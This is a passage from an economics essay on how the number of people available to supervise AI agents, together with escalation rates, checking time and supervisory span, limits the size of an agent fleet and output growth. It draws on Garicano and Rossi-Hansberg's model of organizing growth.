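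The table starts from 17.3 million American supervisors and changes one or two quantities at a time. It leaves out the supervisors' own managers and the spare time that supervisors need for busy periods. If they can be busy only 70% of the time, every fleet in the table is 30% smaller.

| Change | Agents per supervisor | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 346 million |
| Requests fall from 20% of tasks to 10% | 30 | 519 million |
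| Each request takes 5 minutes instead of 10 | 30 | 519 million |
| Each check takes 30 seconds instead of a minute | 24 | 415 million |
| Twice as many people supervise | 20 | 692 million |
| Requests fall to 1% of tasks | 55 | 944 million |
| Requests fall to 1% and nobody checks results | 600 | 10 billion |

Doubling the number of supervisors doubles the fleet. Halving any other quantity increases it by less. But doubling the supervisors takes another 17 million people out of their present work, and adding supervisors can only expand the fleet to ten times its original size, because by then everybody is a supervisor.

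Halving the escalation rate enlarges the fleet a workforce can direct as much as halving the time per request does, but the escalation rate could in principle fall much further. If agents become good enough, they could go from escalating 20% of tasks to escalating 1% or 0.1%. The time per request can't fall as far because a person needs some minimum time to understand a question, and a request about a contract will probably never take as little time as one about a dark traffic light.

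The last two rows show that reducing requests helps much more when nobody needs to check the results. If somebody still checks every result, cutting requests to a twentieth makes the fleet only 2.7 times as large, because the minute of checking sets a minimum supervision time that caps the span at 60. Without checking, the same cut makes the fleet twenty times as large, raising the span from 30 to 600.

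So the escalation rate matters most in work where failures are obvious, such as driving or code with very thorough tests. In most office work, checking time probably matters more. It is also the quantity with the least evidence, because neither the span of 3 nor Waymo's ratio includes it.

### A higher level or faster growth

A limit on the level of output keeps output every year below what it could be, while a limit on growth makes output increase more slowly. Over several decades the consequences are very different, because a difference in growth rates compounds, unlike a difference in levels.

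Two hypothetical countries have equal labor forces that grow by 1.2% a year, the world average between 2000 and 2023 in Gresser's figures. In both, a tenth of the people supervise agents, with a span of 10 in the first country and 40 in the second. The second country's fleet is 4.3 times as large at the start and still 4.3 times as large fifty years later, because both fleets grow by 1.2% a year.

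If the first country widened its span from 10 to 40 over ten years, its fleet would grow by about 17% a year. Someone measuring growth mid-decade might think the limit had gone, but growth would return to 1.2% once the span stopped widening. To keep the fleet growing by 10% a year, the span would have to widen by almost 9% a year indefinitely, doubling about every eight years, and a supervision floor would eventually prevent that.

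Output can still grow faster than the fleet if each agent does more valuable work for the same amount of supervision. *Organizing Growth*, which Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg circulated in 2007 and published in revised form in 2012, separates these two sources of growth. Its model has human workers rather than AI agents, but the distinction carries over.

In the model, a new technology sets how much a solved problem is worth. At first everyone works alone and throws away the problems they can't solve. People can see only afterwards which valuable problems went to waste, so in the next period some specialize in those. Each later period adds another layer of experts, who specialize in the problems the previous layer couldn't solve. Each layer deals with rarer problems than the last, so it contributes less.

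In the following example, the gains from adding layers of experts shrink quickly. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1, the helping cost is 0.2, and learning costs just enough that a person working alone would learn to solve 90% of problems. That person earns 0.67 per period after the cost of learning. One layer of experts raises income per person to 0.805, and a second raises it to 0.815. Income never exceeds 0.816, no matter how many more layers the economy adds.

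Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg prove that this happens generally in their model. With a given technology, output per person rises toward a ceiling, so growth falls to zero. Only a better technology raises the ceiling. They assume that learning costs rise in proportion to the technology's value, so a technology that is twice as good doubles all the numbers in the example. Switching lowers output at first, because the experts' knowledge belongs to the old technology and the economy has to rebuild its layers. In one simulation, people change technology every 21 periods, and output per person falls after each change before it passes its old peak.

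In this model, widening the span of control works like adding layers. It gets more out of existing agents, but the gain tapers off. Agents that can do more valuable kinds of work resemble a new technology. A tool restriction that holds spans down would therefore lower the level of output but wouldn't stop growth, as long as the tools kept improving.

The restriction would also affect growth if it slowed that improvement. Supervised agents already do a good deal of AI research, and narrower spans would mean fewer of them. That might slow progress for a while, although it need not lower the long-run rate. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite the economist Charles Jones's observation that more researchers don't necessarily raise the rate of growth. The same is true in their own model, where the share of people who are experts peaks just before a change of technology, when further knowledge about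 the old one is worth least.

Better organization can also reduce growth in the model, where people can spend effort on exploiting the present technology or on developing the next one. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, they need fewer layers and finish with each technology sooner, so growth rises. When help becomes easier to get, large organizations become more attractive, and people may keep building them around the old technology for longer. If people care little about the future, or if inventors keep little of what an invention is worth, growth falls and can even stop when help is moderately easy to get. When help becomes very easy to get, spans are so wide that one or two layers are enough to get nearly all the benefit, and growth rises again.

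Even where growth falls, people are better off when help becomes easier to get, because the model measures welfare from the point of view of those alive at the start, who gain now and discount the later loss. In an economy of supervised agents, the risk would be that firms work more on better screens and procedures for the agents they already have, and less on better agents. There is little sign of this so far, since AI companies are working on both at once.

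### What the calculation leaves out

The fleet cannot be larger than the number of agents that people can direct, but other limits may keep it smaller. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* models employment as the smallest of three quantities: the number of workers that managers can coordinate, the number of tasks worth doing, and the number of workers available. For AI agents, the third quantity would be the number that the available computers can run.

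If each agent used a kilowatt of electricity, a billion agents would need 1,000 gigawatts, about the output of a thousand large nuclear reactors. The kilowatt is only an illustration, and an agent that works slowly or shares its hardware would use less. At a span of 40, a tenth of the United States labor force could supervise two-thirds of those agents, and the country would probably run out of power before it ran out of supervisors.

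Agents also need capital other than computers. An agent that designs a factory adds little until somebody builds it. The production function in Sytsma's comparison can show how much this matters. Suppose that capital's share of output is one third, each agent does the work of one person, and a tenth of the American labor force stops its own work to supervise them. The table gives output as a multiple of what it would be without agents.

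| Span | Agents | Output if other capital stays the same | Output once capital has grown in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 million | 1.07 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 156 million | 1.48 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 675 million | 2.85 | 4.8 |

With a span of 3, the economy gains little, because the work of 35 million agents mostly makes up for the work that 17 million people no longer do. A span fifteen times as large would not be worth much more if there were no buyers for what the agents made or no useful work left for them. Software firms have long lists of postponed repairs that agents could work through, but a town needs only so many tax returns.

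The calculation also assumes that all supervisors are alike. It moves 17 million Americans into supervision whether or not they know enough to judge the work, and someone who can check an invoice may not be able to check a drug trial. If the agents worked mainly in fields with few experts, the number of those experts would limit the size of the fleet, and moving other workers into supervision would not increase it.

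The calculation also doesn't measure how good the supervisors' decisions are, so in every table here hasty answers only make the fleet larger. If a supervisor catches 90% of faults with 20 agents but only 60% with 40, the larger fleet produces twice as much work and eight times as many undetected faults.
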